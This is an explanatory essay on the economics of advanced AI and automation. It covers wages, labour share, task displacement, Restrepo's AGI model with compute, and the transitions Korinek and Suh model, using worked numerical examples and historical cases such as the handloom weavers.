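# The value of human work under advanced automation: wages, bargaining power and the case for preserving human roles

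## What gives human work its value

Most adults live mainly on what they earn from work, and governments raise much of their revenue by taxing those earnings. Advances in artificial intelligence have led economists to ask what would happen if machines could do most or all paid work. The question covers wages, the division of income between workers and owners, employees' bargaining power with employers, citizens' influence over their governments, and whether to keep people in jobs that machines could do. People who disagree about it often mean different things by "the value of work". The phrase has at least five meanings, and a new technology can raise the value of work in one sense while lowering it in another.

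### Five meanings of value

The real wage is what an hour of work can buy. The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers as wages and benefits; the rest goes to owners as profit, interest and rent. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) connects the two with the identity w = λ(Y/L), in which the wage (w) equals the labour share (λ) multiplied by output per unit of labour (Y/L). A fall in the labour share therefore lowers the wage only if output per hour grows too slowly to make up for it.

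Suppose an economy has a fixed number of workers, working fixed hours at steady prices, and new machines triple what it produces.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 300 |
| Wages | 60 | 90 |
| Income of owners | 40 | 210 |
| Labour share | 60% | 30% |

Output per worker has tripled and the labour share has halved, from 60% to 30%, so the average wage is 3 × ½ = 1.5 times what it was. Owners receive more than five times their old income. The labour share would have had to fall to 20% to leave the average wage unchanged, though many people's own pay could have fallen even as the average rose.

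Autor and Kausik find that the labour share in the United States drifted down between 1954 and 2019 while real wages rose. They attribute about 16% of the wage rise to the falling share itself, reasoning that the automation behind it also raised output. That estimate depends on a fitted production function and assumes competitive markets. If firms had lowered the share by using market power, Autor and Kausik would expect wages to fall too.

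Bargaining power is the ability to obtain a larger share of the gain from an agreement, either through a better outside option (what a side would get without the agreement) or through greater negotiating strength. If an employee adds £200 a day to a firm's revenue, could earn £120 elsewhere and can't be readily replaced, any wage between those figures leaves both sides better off than parting. A rival job offer raises the wage within that range, while software that could take over most of the job lowers it, even if it has also made the employee more productive.

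Political leverage is influence over a government that comes from its need for people's labour, taxes, votes or military service. A state funded by oil can pay its citizens generously while needing little from them. Autor and Kausik note that mineral-rich economies tend to have low labour shares and poor records of democratic freedom, but also that Norway, a democracy, puts its oil profits into a fund that plausibly benefits most of its citizens. Being needed at work does not guarantee political influence either. British cotton workers in the early nineteenth century worked in a booming industry, yet they had no legal right to bargain collectively, and fewer than one adult man in ten could vote before 1832.

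Work also has value beyond pay, both to the worker and to others. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, lists some of the other things a job provides, including a structure for the day, identity, status, company, skill and a sense of contributing. Care for a relative can matter enormously to the person who receives it, even though it may be unpaid. People sometimes give up pay for these goods. In 1820 a British weaver working a handloom at home earned about 99 pence a week, while a cotton factory hand earned 124, yet hundreds of thousands of weavers stayed at their looms. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, cite the historian David Landes, who attributed this to men's unwillingness to trade independence for factory discipline. They accept this as part of the explanation, but add that the weavers had few other openings.

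### Marginal product, substitutes and complements

Economists usually explain wages through the marginal product of labour, the extra output gained from one more hour of work. Suppose another hour of labour at a bakery would add £20 of bread, net of ingredients, while the going wage is £15. The owner gains £5 by hiring for that hour. Other bakeries can make the same gain, so they compete for staff and the wage rises. Each additional hour also adds less than the one before, since the ovens are filling up. Owners stop hiring when the last hour adds only as much as it costs, and because one worker's hour is as good as another's, every hour is paid that amount. This result depends on employers competing and workers being able to leave. Where workers cannot easily leave, the employer has monopsony power and can pay them less than the value they add.

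Wages depend on labour's marginal product, which is what the last hour of work adds to output, and this can fall while average output per hour rises. Suppose ten people in a workshop make 100 units a day and the tenth adds 6 of them. Each earns the equivalent of 6 units. A new machine lifts output to 200 but leaves less for an extra person to do, so the tenth now adds only 3. Output per person has doubled, but the wage has halved. Acemoglu and Johnson point out that nothing in economic theory rules this out. Average and marginal product rise in proportion under the popular Cobb-Douglas production function, and many economists have treated that special case as the general rule.

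A machine is a complement to a given kind of labour if it raises that labour's marginal product and a substitute if it lowers it. The same technology can complement some workers and substitute for others. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) lists customer service, routine coding, legal clerking and translation among the work for which AI substitutes. In its model, the people who do such work move into tasks that AI does not perform, at lower wages. Other workers do jobs that AI makes more productive, and some do jobs that AI neither complements nor substitutes for.

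The cotton trade went through both cases within a lifetime. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours of labour in the early 1700s and about 300 by 1795, according to figures collected by Acemoglu and Johnson. The cheap yarn still had to be woven by hand, so spinning machines complemented the work of weavers, who by some accounts earned 40 shillings for a four-day week in the 1780s and 1790s. The power loom then mechanised weaving itself. Handloom weavers' weekly pay fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820, while the number of power looms rose from about 2,400 in 1813 to over 14,000. The power loom can hardly explain the whole fall in pay, because factories employed only some 11,000 weavers in 1820, against 240,000 at handlooms. Handloom weaving was also easy to learn and kept drawing people in even as pay fell.

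The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) derives two thresholds for σ between labour and AI. More AI lowers the labour share when σ is above 1, but it lowers the wage only when σ is above 1/α, where α is the share of income going to ordinary physical capital such as buildings. If α is one third, the second threshold is 3, so when σ is between 1 and 3, more AI raises the wage while reducing labour's share, as in the 100-to-300 example. The result assumes a fixed stock of physical capital. The thresholds differ because AI displaces labour but also makes the economy larger, so displacement has to be considerably stronger to cut the wage than to cut the share.

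### What machines can do and what it pays to have them do

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means technology that can do every economically valuable task if given enough compute, the computing capacity available to run AI systems. This definition follows *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), which compares AGI to a recipe and compute to the ingredient it uses up. AI capital is the wider stock of chips, data centres, models and robots that do work, together with the ownership claims on them. Whoever holds those claims receives the income the machines generate.

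Work that can be automated is not always worth automating. If the compute needed to replace an hour of a restorer's work could earn £50 elsewhere, and the restorer charges £30, a sensible owner hires the restorer. Restrepo builds his model on this distinction between the automation that is possible and the automation that actually happens.

In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026), Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues identified 420 tasks across 263 American occupations that computer vision, software that interprets images, might do. They asked experts how accurate the software would have to be and compared the cost of reaching that accuracy with the wages saved. The cost of improving accuracy rises steeply when accuracy is already high, so firms often do best to automate part of a task and leave the rest to people. For a firm building its own system, the work worth automating accounted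 for only about 11% of the pay attached to these tasks. That figure rises sharply if all firms doing the same task share one system and split its development cost.

General-purpose AI agents, which carry out multi-step jobs on their own, are already shared in this way, and the gap looks narrower for them. Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, observes that an agent can usually either do a task more cheaply than a person or not do it at all, with few tasks in between. His employer METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, has tried to find the budget at which people become better value. It used a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model, in which human contributors need roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain. METR gave agents more than $10,000 to spend. They beat people at small budgets but then stopped finding improvements, and the crossing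 point was between zero and $3,000 depending on the model. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real gains, while the later GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made significant ones, so the crossing point was moving with each generation of models. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the opposite possibility, that the cost of the best agents could grow faster than the length of the tasks they can finish, which would make them less competitive with people over time. Cunningham's observation counts against this, because Ord's scenario would produce many tasks that agents can do only at more than the human price.

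### From Ricardo to machines that could do the new tasks

The economist David Ricardo told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he retracted this view in "On Machinery", a chapter he added to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. The chapter gives the example of a capitalist who has £7,000 in buildings and tools and spends £13,000 a year on wages. His workers produce £15,000 worth of food and necessaries, of which he consumes £2,000 as profit. One year he sets half of them to building a machine. He ends that year with a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500, takes his usual £2,000, and has £5,500 left for wages. His profit is unchanged, but the money available for wages has fallen by more than half.

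The example assumes that employers pay wages out of a stock of goods saved from the year before, a theory economists have since dropped. Ricardo also admitted that real inventions arrive gradually, and he expected cheaper goods to let owners save more and hire again. He opposed discouraging machinery because capital would go abroad. The part of his argument that has lasted is that owners install machines for reasons unrelated to whether they raise the demand for labour. In a letter of 1821 he wrote that if machinery could do all the work that labour does, "there would be no demand for labor".

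For more than a century that limit looked remote. John Maynard Keynes, in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), used the term "technological unemployment" for what happens when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it, and he called it "a temporary phase of maladjustment". He predicted that living standards in progressive countries would rise between fourfold and eightfold within a hundred years. People might then share out the remaining work in fifteen-hour weeks, chiefly because most would need some work to be content. Kaushik Basu, in Project Syndicate's *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren*, says the prediction about work was far from accurate. People kept finding new uses for labour. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute much of the eventual rise in wages to these new tasks, but stress that they were not widespread in Britain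 until after about 1850, too late for the weavers of 1820.

Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, explains the value of labour by its scarcity relative to other inputs. Before industrialisation, land was scarce, and population grew until an extra worker added only enough output for subsistence. Industry made capital reproducible while labour grew slowly, so labour became the bottleneck, and its returns rose about twentyfold along with output. AGI with capable robots would make labour reproducible too. Korinek writes output as Y = A·F(K, L + M), where A is technology, K is ordinary capital, and machines M add to human labour L. New tasks do not keep wages up in this equation, because a machine that can do anything a person can do can also take on the new tasks.

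Restrepo reaches a gentler result for wages, which stay positive in his model while the labour share goes to zero, and he concludes that growth would no longer depend on people. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) replies directly that people will be missed, because unchecked machine work can accumulate output that only looks valuable, and someone has to set the aims, verify the results and carry the liability. However, Restrepo's definition of AGI already covers checking, since checking is valuable work. The reply therefore succeeds only if machines cannot reliably verify other machines, in which case AGI in his sense has not arrived, or if laws and customers require a person to be answerable regardless of what machines can do.

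## How automating some tasks changes the pay for the rest

Automation has so far mostly taken over parts of jobs and left the rest to people. Payroll software calculates what each employee is owed, but a clerk still sorts out the disputed cases. The software's effect on the clerk's pay depends partly on how much money it saves and partly on which tasks it leaves to the clerk.

### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

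Economists analyse such cases with the task model, which Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed. A product requires many tasks, and a firm gives each one to whichever worker or machine does it most cheaply. Restrepo's review of the theory and evidence, *Automation* (2023), treats a machine as a perfect substitute for a person within a narrow task, such as welding a car part, but not in making the whole car. Automation means machines become able to do a task that only people could do before. The people who did it lose that work and must compete for the tasks that remain, which is called the displacement effect. But automation also has a productivity effect. The task now costs less, so the product gets cheaper, output grows and firms need more of the work that machines can't do.

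Suppose an economy's output takes ten tasks, each accounting for a tenth of all spending, and people do eight of them. The labour share is then 80%. If existing machines take over one of those eight tasks, the share drops to 70%. Since the average wage equals the labour share times output per worker, output per worker has to rise by about 14% to keep the wage where it was. A 25% rise would increase the wage by about 9%, while a 5% rise would leave it about 8% lower.

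Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so" for automation that displaces workers but saves little. In Robohub's *Study finds stronger links between automation and inequality*, Acemoglu gives self-checkout tills and automated telephone menus as examples. With self-checkout, the shop saves a cashier's wage, but the customer now does the scanning and the shop's costs barely fall, so it has no reason to hire anyone else or pay them more. Restrepo measures the saving as roughly the percentage gap between the cost of doing a task with workers and with the machine. The gap is small when the machine is mediocre or wages are low, which is one reason firms are more tempted to automate well-paid jobs.

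The ten-task example held the stock of machines fixed, but in Restrepo's review firms can buy any number of machines at a constant price. If workers were also interchangeable, automation could not lower the real wage in his model, because competition would turn every cost saving into lower prices and only workers would gain from them. Wages can still fall for particular groups if the savings are modest and the people who lost a task cannot easily move into others.

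Most of the studies that Restrepo surveys find that firms that automate increase their sales and employment relative to competitors, while paying out a smaller share of their income in wages. But a parts maker with new robots may be winning orders from a rival that is laying people off. Hiring by firms that automate is therefore weak evidence about whether automation displaces workers across the economy.

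New tasks counteract displacement, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect. In their model, new tasks at which people have an advantage always raise both the labour share and the demand for labour. Using industry data, they attribute slow employment growth over the three decades before their 2019 article to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, point out that new jobs keep appearing, and that American statistical agencies did not recognise web designer as a job before 1990 or data scientist before 2018. They add that the new work usually goes to different people, and that displaced factory workers rarely became programmers. New tasks can therefore restore the labour share even if the pay of displaced workers does not recover.

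### Easy tasks and hard tasks

Bookkeeping clerks and warehouse inventory clerks both lost much of their routine work to computers after 1980. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) compared what happened to the two groups in the United States. The pay figures below are hourly and adjusted for inflation.

| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping clerks: jobs | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% |
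| Bookkeeping clerks: pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Inventory clerks: jobs | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Inventory clerks: pay | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

David Autor and Neil Thompson of MIT attribute the difference to the tasks that computers left for people. Accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic, leaving clerks with problem-solving and the more complex reconciliations. People who could only file and add no longer qualified for the job, so qualified workers became scarcer. In warehouses, scanners and inventory systems took over tracking and pricing calculations that had once required training, leaving mainly counting and stocking. Far more people could now do the job, and many took it.

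The growth of online retail must account for some of the extra warehouse jobs, but on its own it would have pushed pay up. When jobs and pay move in opposite directions, a likely reason is that the number of people able to do the work has changed. The argument assumes that each worker has to do all of an occupation's remaining tasks, so it applies less where an employer can split a job in two and give the easy half to a lower-paid worker.

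Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 occupations. They measured expertise by scoring the words in official job descriptions, treating rare words that belong to one field, such as "conduit" for electricians, as signs of expert work. On this scale, an electrician's work is about 1.3 standard deviations more expert than a proofreader's. They then compared job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks had disappeared and which were new.

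For a given change in the number of tasks, pay rose by about 18% relative to other occupations when an occupation's expertise requirement rose by one standard deviation. But a rise of a tenth of a standard deviation also went with about 5% fewer jobs. An occupation whose number of tasks grew by 10% had about 3% higher pay and 14% more jobs.

These effects are large per standard deviation, but expertise changed very little. It rose most in clerical work, of all the broad groups, by about 0.03 standard deviations a decade, which on these estimates is worth roughly half a per cent of pay. Changes in expertise alone account for less than 4% of the variation in pay growth between occupations. Word frequency is a noisy measure, which would make the estimates too low, but they are far too small to explain a 39% pay rise for bookkeepers.

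Autor and Thompson also ran a test that comes closer to showing cause and effect. They predicted each occupation's change in expertise from the routine tasks it contained in 1977, since computers were about to take over many of those tasks. Pay rose in occupations predicted to gain expertise and fell in those predicted to lose it. The estimated effect on employment was close to zero until they dropped four occupations, among them telephone operators and textile machine operators, whose employment had collapsed. Those four fit poorly with the theory, which assumes that every occupation keeps some tasks that machines can't do. Average pay can also rise because less expert workers have left, and the data were not precise enough to separate this from raises for those who stayed.

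The same job can go through both changes, one after the other. Amazon's inventory systems removed much of the thinking from warehouse work, and the company now plans for robots to replace more than half a million warehouse jobs. Autor and Thompson expect that this could leave fewer jobs, but more technical and better-paid ones.

### The last human task in a chain

When a product needs all of its tasks done, automating most of them can make the remaining ones very valuable. Suppose a building survey takes ten steps, each an hour's work at £20, so the survey costs £200. Software then takes over nine steps at £1 each. If clients will pay £100 for a survey, an hour on the tenth step can now be worth up to £91, because the other nine are useless without it.

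Whether the surveyor gets the £91 depends on how many other people can do that step. If many can, competition keeps the pay near £20 and clients get a survey for £29, but the pay climbs towards £91 if few can. Even at £20, labour makes up 69% of the cost, although machines do nine tenths of the steps. Restrepo gives the general condition, which is that tasks are complements. This means the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1, so tasks that become cheaper also shrink as a share of total cost. When a firm automates, this limits the fall in its labour share, which in the example still dropped from 100% to 69%.

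The premium ends when software can do the tenth step as well. If that step also costs £1, a survey costs £10 and nobody will pay a person more than £1 to do the step. The £91 reflected the value of the whole survey, and the surveyor could earn it only while no machine could complete the survey.

Autor and Thompson's model has a similar turning point. Pay in an occupation rises as machines take over its easier tasks, until they take over the last task that needs expertise. Anyone can then do the remaining work, so newcomers enter and pay drops to the level of other jobs that need no training. Employment in the occupation jumps at first, then slowly shrinks. High and rising pay is therefore poor evidence that a job is safe, since the model also predicts it shortly before the fall. Pay stops falling at that level only because the model assumes that some work needing no training is left for people,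 which would not be true under full automation.

### When more AI lowers the labour share, and when it lowers the wage

So far the machines have been learning to do new things. An economy can also simply acquire more AI capital of a given kind, and then the outcome turns on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI. The thresholds above which more AI lowers the labour share (σ = 1) and the wage (σ = 1/α) come from the production function in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*:

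Y = K^α · [H^ρ + (φa)^ρ]^((1−α)/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here K is ordinary capital such as buildings, α is its share of income, H is hours of human work, a is the stock of AI capital and φ is its productivity. Let s be AI's part of the income that AI and labour earn between them. If K and H stay fixed, 1% more AI capital has these effects:

- Output rises by (1 − α)s per cent.
- The labour share changes by (1/σ − 1)s per cent.
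- The wage changes by the sum of the two, which is (1/σ − α)s per cent.

The table shows the effect of 10% more AI capital when α = 1/3 and AI starts with a fifth of the joint income (s = 0.2), which makes the initial labour share 53%.

| σ | Output | Labour share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1.3% | +2.0% | +3.3% |
| 2 | +1.3% | −1.0% | +0.3% |
| 5 | +1.3% | −1.6% | −0.3% |

The changes in the labour share are percentages of the share itself, so a 1% fall takes it from 53.3% of income to 52.8%. At σ = 0.5, AI is a poor replacement for people, so more AI makes their work scarcer and better paid. At σ = 2, workers get a smaller share of a larger output, and their pay rises slightly. At σ = 5, displacement outweighs the growth in output, and pay falls.

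That last result depends on holding the stock of buildings and other ordinary capital fixed, so that extra AI has to share it with the existing workers. If owners kept adding ordinary capital until its return was back at its original level, the wage would rise under the same production function at every finite σ, so a wage loss of this kind could be temporary. The labour share would still be lower after that adjustment whenever σ was above 1.

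Nobody has good direct estimates of σ for AI. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* cites studies of capital and labour in general, which mostly concern older machines. Most of them put σ between 0.4 and 0.7, and the highest estimate is about 1.3. The paper assumes 2 for AI to be cautious. Restrepo also shows that the σ = 1 rule does not cover machines that take over a task from workers. The labour share of the adopting firm or industry then falls whatever σ is, because machines now do work that people used to do. The low historical estimates are therefore somewhat reassuring about adding more of the same machines, but much less so about introducing more capable ones.

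### Can a falling labour share raise wages?

Autor and Kausik argued in January 2026 that in rich countries a fall in the labour share is likely to raise the average wage. They call this the automation paradox. Wages would be zero if the labour share were zero, but at a share of 100% machines would be adding nothing, and output might be low. Under fairly general conditions the wage peaks at a share in between, and Autor and Kausik prove that this share depends only on the amount of capital per hour of work. A country with plenty of machines and a labour share above that level has people doing tasks that its machines could do more productively. Shifting some of those tasks to machines would raise output by proportionally more than it lowered the labour share, so the average wage would rise.

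They estimate that the United States and eleven other industrial countries are all above the peak. In the United States, a 1% fall in the labour share, such as from 60% to 59.4%, would raise the average wage by about 2.4%. In the other eleven countries, the labour share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021, which they calculate held back wage growth by about 6%.

The result requires constant returns to scale (doubling all inputs doubles output) as well as competitive markets. It also requires that the fall in the labour share come from new technology, or from capital accumulation with σ above 1. Autor and Kausik estimate σ at 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for the rest, so on their figures capital accumulation alone would have raised the labour share. Their argument therefore depends on technology that moves tasks from people to machines, as in the task model.

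The estimates depend on the units in which capital is measured. In the formula that Autor and Kausik fit, the gain from shifting tasks to machines depends mainly on the logarithm of capital per hour of work. They count capital in dollars or euros. Their American estimate implies a figure of around 200, which has a logarithm of about 5. If capital were counted in thousands of dollars, the figure would be 0.2, its logarithm would be negative, and the main term would imply that output falls as machines take on more tasks. The economically relevant measure is how many hours of work a machine can replace, which national accounts do not record. The theorem is unaffected, but the claim that all twelve countries are above the peak is much less certain than the small margins of error imply.

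The claim, even if right, is only about the average. Autor and Kausik accept that pay could fall in some sectors, and that income would become more unequal because a minority owns most of the capital. The average wage in the United States rose between 1980 and 2018, but in Autor and Thompson's figures, real hourly pay fell by about 2% a decade for men who had not finished high school and rose by about 11% a decade for men with graduate degrees. Automation was only one cause. The 13% fall in inventory clerks' pay already allows for cheaper goods, so a higher average would help those clerks only if they found better jobs, owned some of the capital or received part of the gain through the government.

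## What human work earns once machines can do every task

The task model assumes that people always have some work that machines can't do. Restrepo drops this assumption in his model of AGI and finds that people's wages would equal the value of the compute needed to do their work. Wages could be higher than before AI existed, but adding compute to the economy would no longer raise them.

### Two premises about compute

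Restrepo assumes that AGI arrives, so that for every kind of work some finite amount of compute, α, does as much as one worker. Until someone finds a method, α is infinite. Better algorithms then lower it until it settles at a fixed number above zero. He also assumes that the total stock of compute, though limited at any moment, grows without end. Physical work fits into the model if "compute" includes the energy and machinery that computers control. The amount done of any kind of work is

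X = L + Q/α

where L is the number of people doing it and Q is the compute assigned to it. If it takes 1,000 units of compute to replace a bricklayer, three bricklayers and 2,000 units do the work of five. Total output depends on the amounts of all the different kinds of work, with constant returns to scale.

In *Discussion*, a published comment on the model, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) consider endless growth in compute the more doubtful premise. They note that annual gains in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018, although gains in graphics chips held up for longer. Better algorithms can make up for slower progress in chips. By their figures, improvements in the algorithms behind language models between 2014 and 2023 were equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in compute, while more efficient hardware contributed a factor of 45. Restrepo's main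 results require compute to become large enough eventually, however slowly.

### Why machines end up doing all bottleneck work

A type of work is a bottleneck if the economy can keep growing only if the amount of that work, or its price, rises without limit. Restrepo suggests food production, energy, logistics, science and national security as examples. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price levels off. His examples include crafts, hospitality, customer support, judging and academic economics.

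Supplementary work is a narrower category than these examples suggest. In the podcast *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, the economists Benzell and Fradkin discuss a version in which work is supplementary whenever its elasticity of substitution with other work is above 1. But in the standard production function with a constant elasticity σ, the price of a fixed input rises in proportion to output raised to the power 1/σ. At σ = 4, output has to grow 10,000-fold to raise the price tenfold, but the price has no ceiling, so the work is a bottleneck by Restrepo's definition. Work is supplementary only if people eventually stop bidding up its price, however rich they become. That may not be true of hospitality or live music. Thompson and colleagues point out that people spend a growing share of their income on entertainment, health care and education as they get richer,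 which a model with constant returns can't represent.

Machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose instead that only people repaired power lines. Total output can grow without limit, because even spreading compute evenly over every kind of work would make output grow in proportion to compute. The number of people who can repair power lines is limited, so the price of a repair would have to rise without limit. Having a machine do the repair costs α times the value of a unit of compute, and that value doesn't rise as compute becomes more plentiful. The price would therefore eventually exceed the cost, and firms would assign compute to repairs. People may still repair lines alongside the machines. Supplementary work can stay entirely human, because its price may never reach the cost of automating it.

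### How output becomes additive

Suppose an economy has 100 workers and needs two kinds of work, desk work and building-site work. Output is the square root of the product of desk work and site work. Replacing a desk worker takes 1 unit of compute, and replacing a site worker takes 100.

While machines can do only desk work, all 100 workers work on sites, and output is √(compute × 100). More compute raises the wage because it makes each worker's labour add more to output. Once machines can do site work too, each worker is equivalent to 100 units of compute, so the economy in effect has a single pool of compute + 10,000 units. If there is enough compute for machines to take on some site work, output is highest when half the pool goes to each kind of work, and it equals 0.05 × (compute + 10,000). Another worker then adds 0.05 × 100 = 5 to output, however much compute there is.

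| Compute | Wage if machines can do desk work only | Wage if machines can do both | Output if machines can do both | Labour share if machines can do both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 500 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 5 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 40,000 | 10 | 5 | 2,500 | 20% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 5 | 50,500 | 1% |

In the top row, machines could do site work but don't, because compute is worth more in desk work. The wage stops rising when compute reaches 10,000 units and some of it moves to site work.

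Restrepo proves that the same thing happens with any number of tasks and any production function with constant returns. If all work is a bottleneck, output approaches

Y = A × (Q + the compute equivalent of all workers)

where Q is now the economy's total compute and A is the output gained from one more unit of it. A worker's compute equivalent is the α of the most compute-hungry work that the worker can do, since that is where a person saves the most compute. The wage is A times this number. People who do supplementary work earn less than that. If they cost more, firms would automate the work, so it can offer them steady jobs but not endlessly rising pay.

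### What the numbers imply for the labour share

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations per second. At the lower figure, four billion workers perform 4 × 10²⁵ in total. If the world's compute matched that, the labour share would be at most one half. With a hundred times as much compute, it would be at most about 1%. Output would have grown about fiftyfold between those two points, as in the last three rows of the table, but the wage would be the same. Restrepo puts the world's present compute at about 10²¹ operations per second, using an estimate from 2023. It would have to double about 15 times to match the workers, and nearly 7 more times to reach a hundred times their total.

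This calculation assumes that replacing a worker takes as many operations as the worker's brain performs, but nobody knows whether it does. Payroll software needs far fewer to do what clerks once did, while a robot plumber might need far more, as well as energy and hardware. The calculation also doesn't give the wage level, which could be comfortable or very low. It doesn't show who owns the compute either, and that determines whether a typical household's income would rise fiftyfold or not at all.

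The flat wage also depends on holding technology fixed. In a second version of Restrepo's model, compute also does scientific research. Technology then grows at the growth rate of compute divided by β, which measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Better technology makes both workers and machines more productive, so his output equation implies that wages grow as fast as technology does. If β is 3 and compute grows by 30% a year, wages grow by 10% a year and output by 40%. The labour share still goes to zero, even though wages are rising quickly. Growth doesn't accelerate without limit, because compute grows at a steady rate. Restrepo also finds that an economy starting with little scientific knowledge relative to its compute should devote a larger share of compute to research early on.

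### When better algorithms lower pay

Better algorithms don't lower the wage if they reduce the compute needed to replace a worker by the same proportion for all work. Halving every α has the same effect as doubling the stock of compute, and once machines do all bottleneck work, the wage doesn't depend on that stock. In the example, a unit of compute becomes twice as valuable, but a site worker saves 50 units instead of 100, so the wage stays at 5.

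Suppose only site work gets easier for machines, and replacing a site worker takes 25 units of compute instead of 100. Compute again becomes twice as valuable, but each site worker saves only a quarter as much of it, so the site worker's wage drops to 2.5. If only desk work gets easier, from 1 unit to a quarter of a unit, the site worker's wage doubles to 10. A skill loses value when AI improves at it faster than at other work. We can therefore infer little about wages from a 22,000-fold improvement in algorithms unless we know which tasks it affected most.

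### The no-AGI zone

Restrepo also proves that total wages can't fall below their level before AI. Suppose 1% of workers, with the same mix of skills as everyone else, moved to a zone without AI and worked as people did before it existed. They would produce 1% of the old output, which equals 1% of the old wage bill because all output went to wages when there was no compute to pay for. The rest of the economy would lose what these workers had been adding, which is 1% of the wage bill with AI. A competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so the move can't raise total output. The wage bill with AI must therefore be at least as large as the old one.

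In the example, an economy without compute would put 50 people at desks and 50 on sites, and each would earn 0.5. With AGI they earn 5. The proof relies on several assumptions:

- Returns to scale are constant, so a small zone produces as much per person as the whole economy once did.
- Markets are competitive. Workers earn their marginal product, and no rearrangement of work could raise output.
- Compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs, so the zone doesn't have to outbid AI firms for land, energy or materials.
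- The old economy had no compute at all.

The result applies to total wages, so people with particular skills can still lose. Restrepo accepts that the proof fails if other inputs are scarce, but argues that the combined income from work and those inputs still couldn't fall. This would help workers only if they owned some of the inputs.

For people working today, the weakest assumption is that the old economy had no compute. Thompson and colleagues object that today's economy is already partly automated, and that going from there to full automation might not benefit workers. The example supports their objection. If machines learn site work when there are already 40,000 units of compute, the wage falls from 10 to 5. A zone could preserve the old wage only if its members took their share of the machines with them, 400 units each. A worker with 400 units produces 20, which the worker and the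 machines' owner used to split evenly. But AGI has doubled the value of compute, so the owner can now earn 20 elsewhere and would demand everything the zone produced.

Seth Benzell raises a similar problem about new investment in his podcast with Andrey Fradkin. If building AI pays better, investors may stop building the tools that make people productive, and the model includes no such tools. Fradkin calls the no-AGI-zone argument "ridiculous". Yet before discussing the model, Benzell and Fradkin both thought average real wages would probably be higher a century after AGI than they are today, putting the chances at 70% and 80%. They can reject the proof and still expect higher wages, because wages could rise for other reasons, such as better technology.

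### Smooth and jagged transitions

Pay could reach its final level gradually or through sudden drops, depending on whether algorithms or compute arrive first. In the example, if the algorithms for site work exist early, while compute is scarce, the wage climbs from 2.5 to 5 as compute grows from 2,500 units to 10,000, and then stays at 5. But if the algorithms arrive only when there are a million units of compute, the wage first climbs to 50 and then suddenly drops to 5.

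Restrepo shows that these patterns hold more generally if all work is a bottleneck and more of one kind of work raises the value of the others. When compute is the constraint, firms automate each skill's tasks in order, starting with the one that needs the least compute. Workers leave each task gradually, and their pay slips while they move, then recovers until firms start automating the next task. Total wages rise throughout. When algorithms are the constraint, firms automate a task as soon as they can. Pay for a skill may then jump up or down, but it always drops when firms automate the last task that workers with that skill can do. Total wages can also fall, but they remain above their level without AI, so this doesn't contradict the no-AGI-zone proof.

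Just before the drop, people earn a premium like the surveyor's £91 for the last step that software couldn't do. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* similarly predicts that pay for work whose results are hard to measure will rise with productivity, then fall towards the cost of compute after a breakthrough in measuring them.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, thinks the present looks more like the jagged transition. He cites the high pay of electricians and other tradespeople, including a premium of about 32% for construction workers on data centre projects. But a rush to build data centres would raise their pay even if AI had automated no jobs, so the premium doesn't show which transition is under way. Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture, with algorithms limiting automation in some fields and the cost of compute limiting it in others.

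### The race between automation and capital

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, conclude that wages "collapse" under full automation, which seems to contradict Restrepo's proof that workers as a group don't lose. The results differ mostly because the models start from different points. In Korinek and Suh's model, machines become able to do tasks one after another, starting with those that need the least compute. The tasks are complements, so workers earn a premium as long as machines are more plentiful in the automated tasks than people are in the human ones.

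One of their examples has ten units of capital for each unit of labour, and tasks that are very poor substitutes for one another. As machines take over the first 83% of tasks, the wage rises nearly sevenfold. It then falls by about 85% before machines reach 91% of tasks, and ends up where it was with no automation. As in Restrepo's proof, the wage ends no lower than it started.

People today are somewhere in between. Korinek and Suh start their simulations with 61% of tasks automated and a labour share of 66%. Their parameters imply that full automation would leave the wage 64% below its starting level. This figure assumes that a unit of capital does exactly as much as a unit of labour in every automated task, so it isn't a forecast. But it does show how workers could earn much less than they do today even if Restrepo's theorem is correct.

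Whether wages fall at all depends partly on whether the tasks people can do ever run out. Korinek and Suh think they might, because a human brain can perform only so much computation. They argue that new occupations wouldn't prevent this, since a job such as writing prompts for AI just recombines mental steps that people already performed. If the tasks do run out, the wage falls to the return on capital however much people save.

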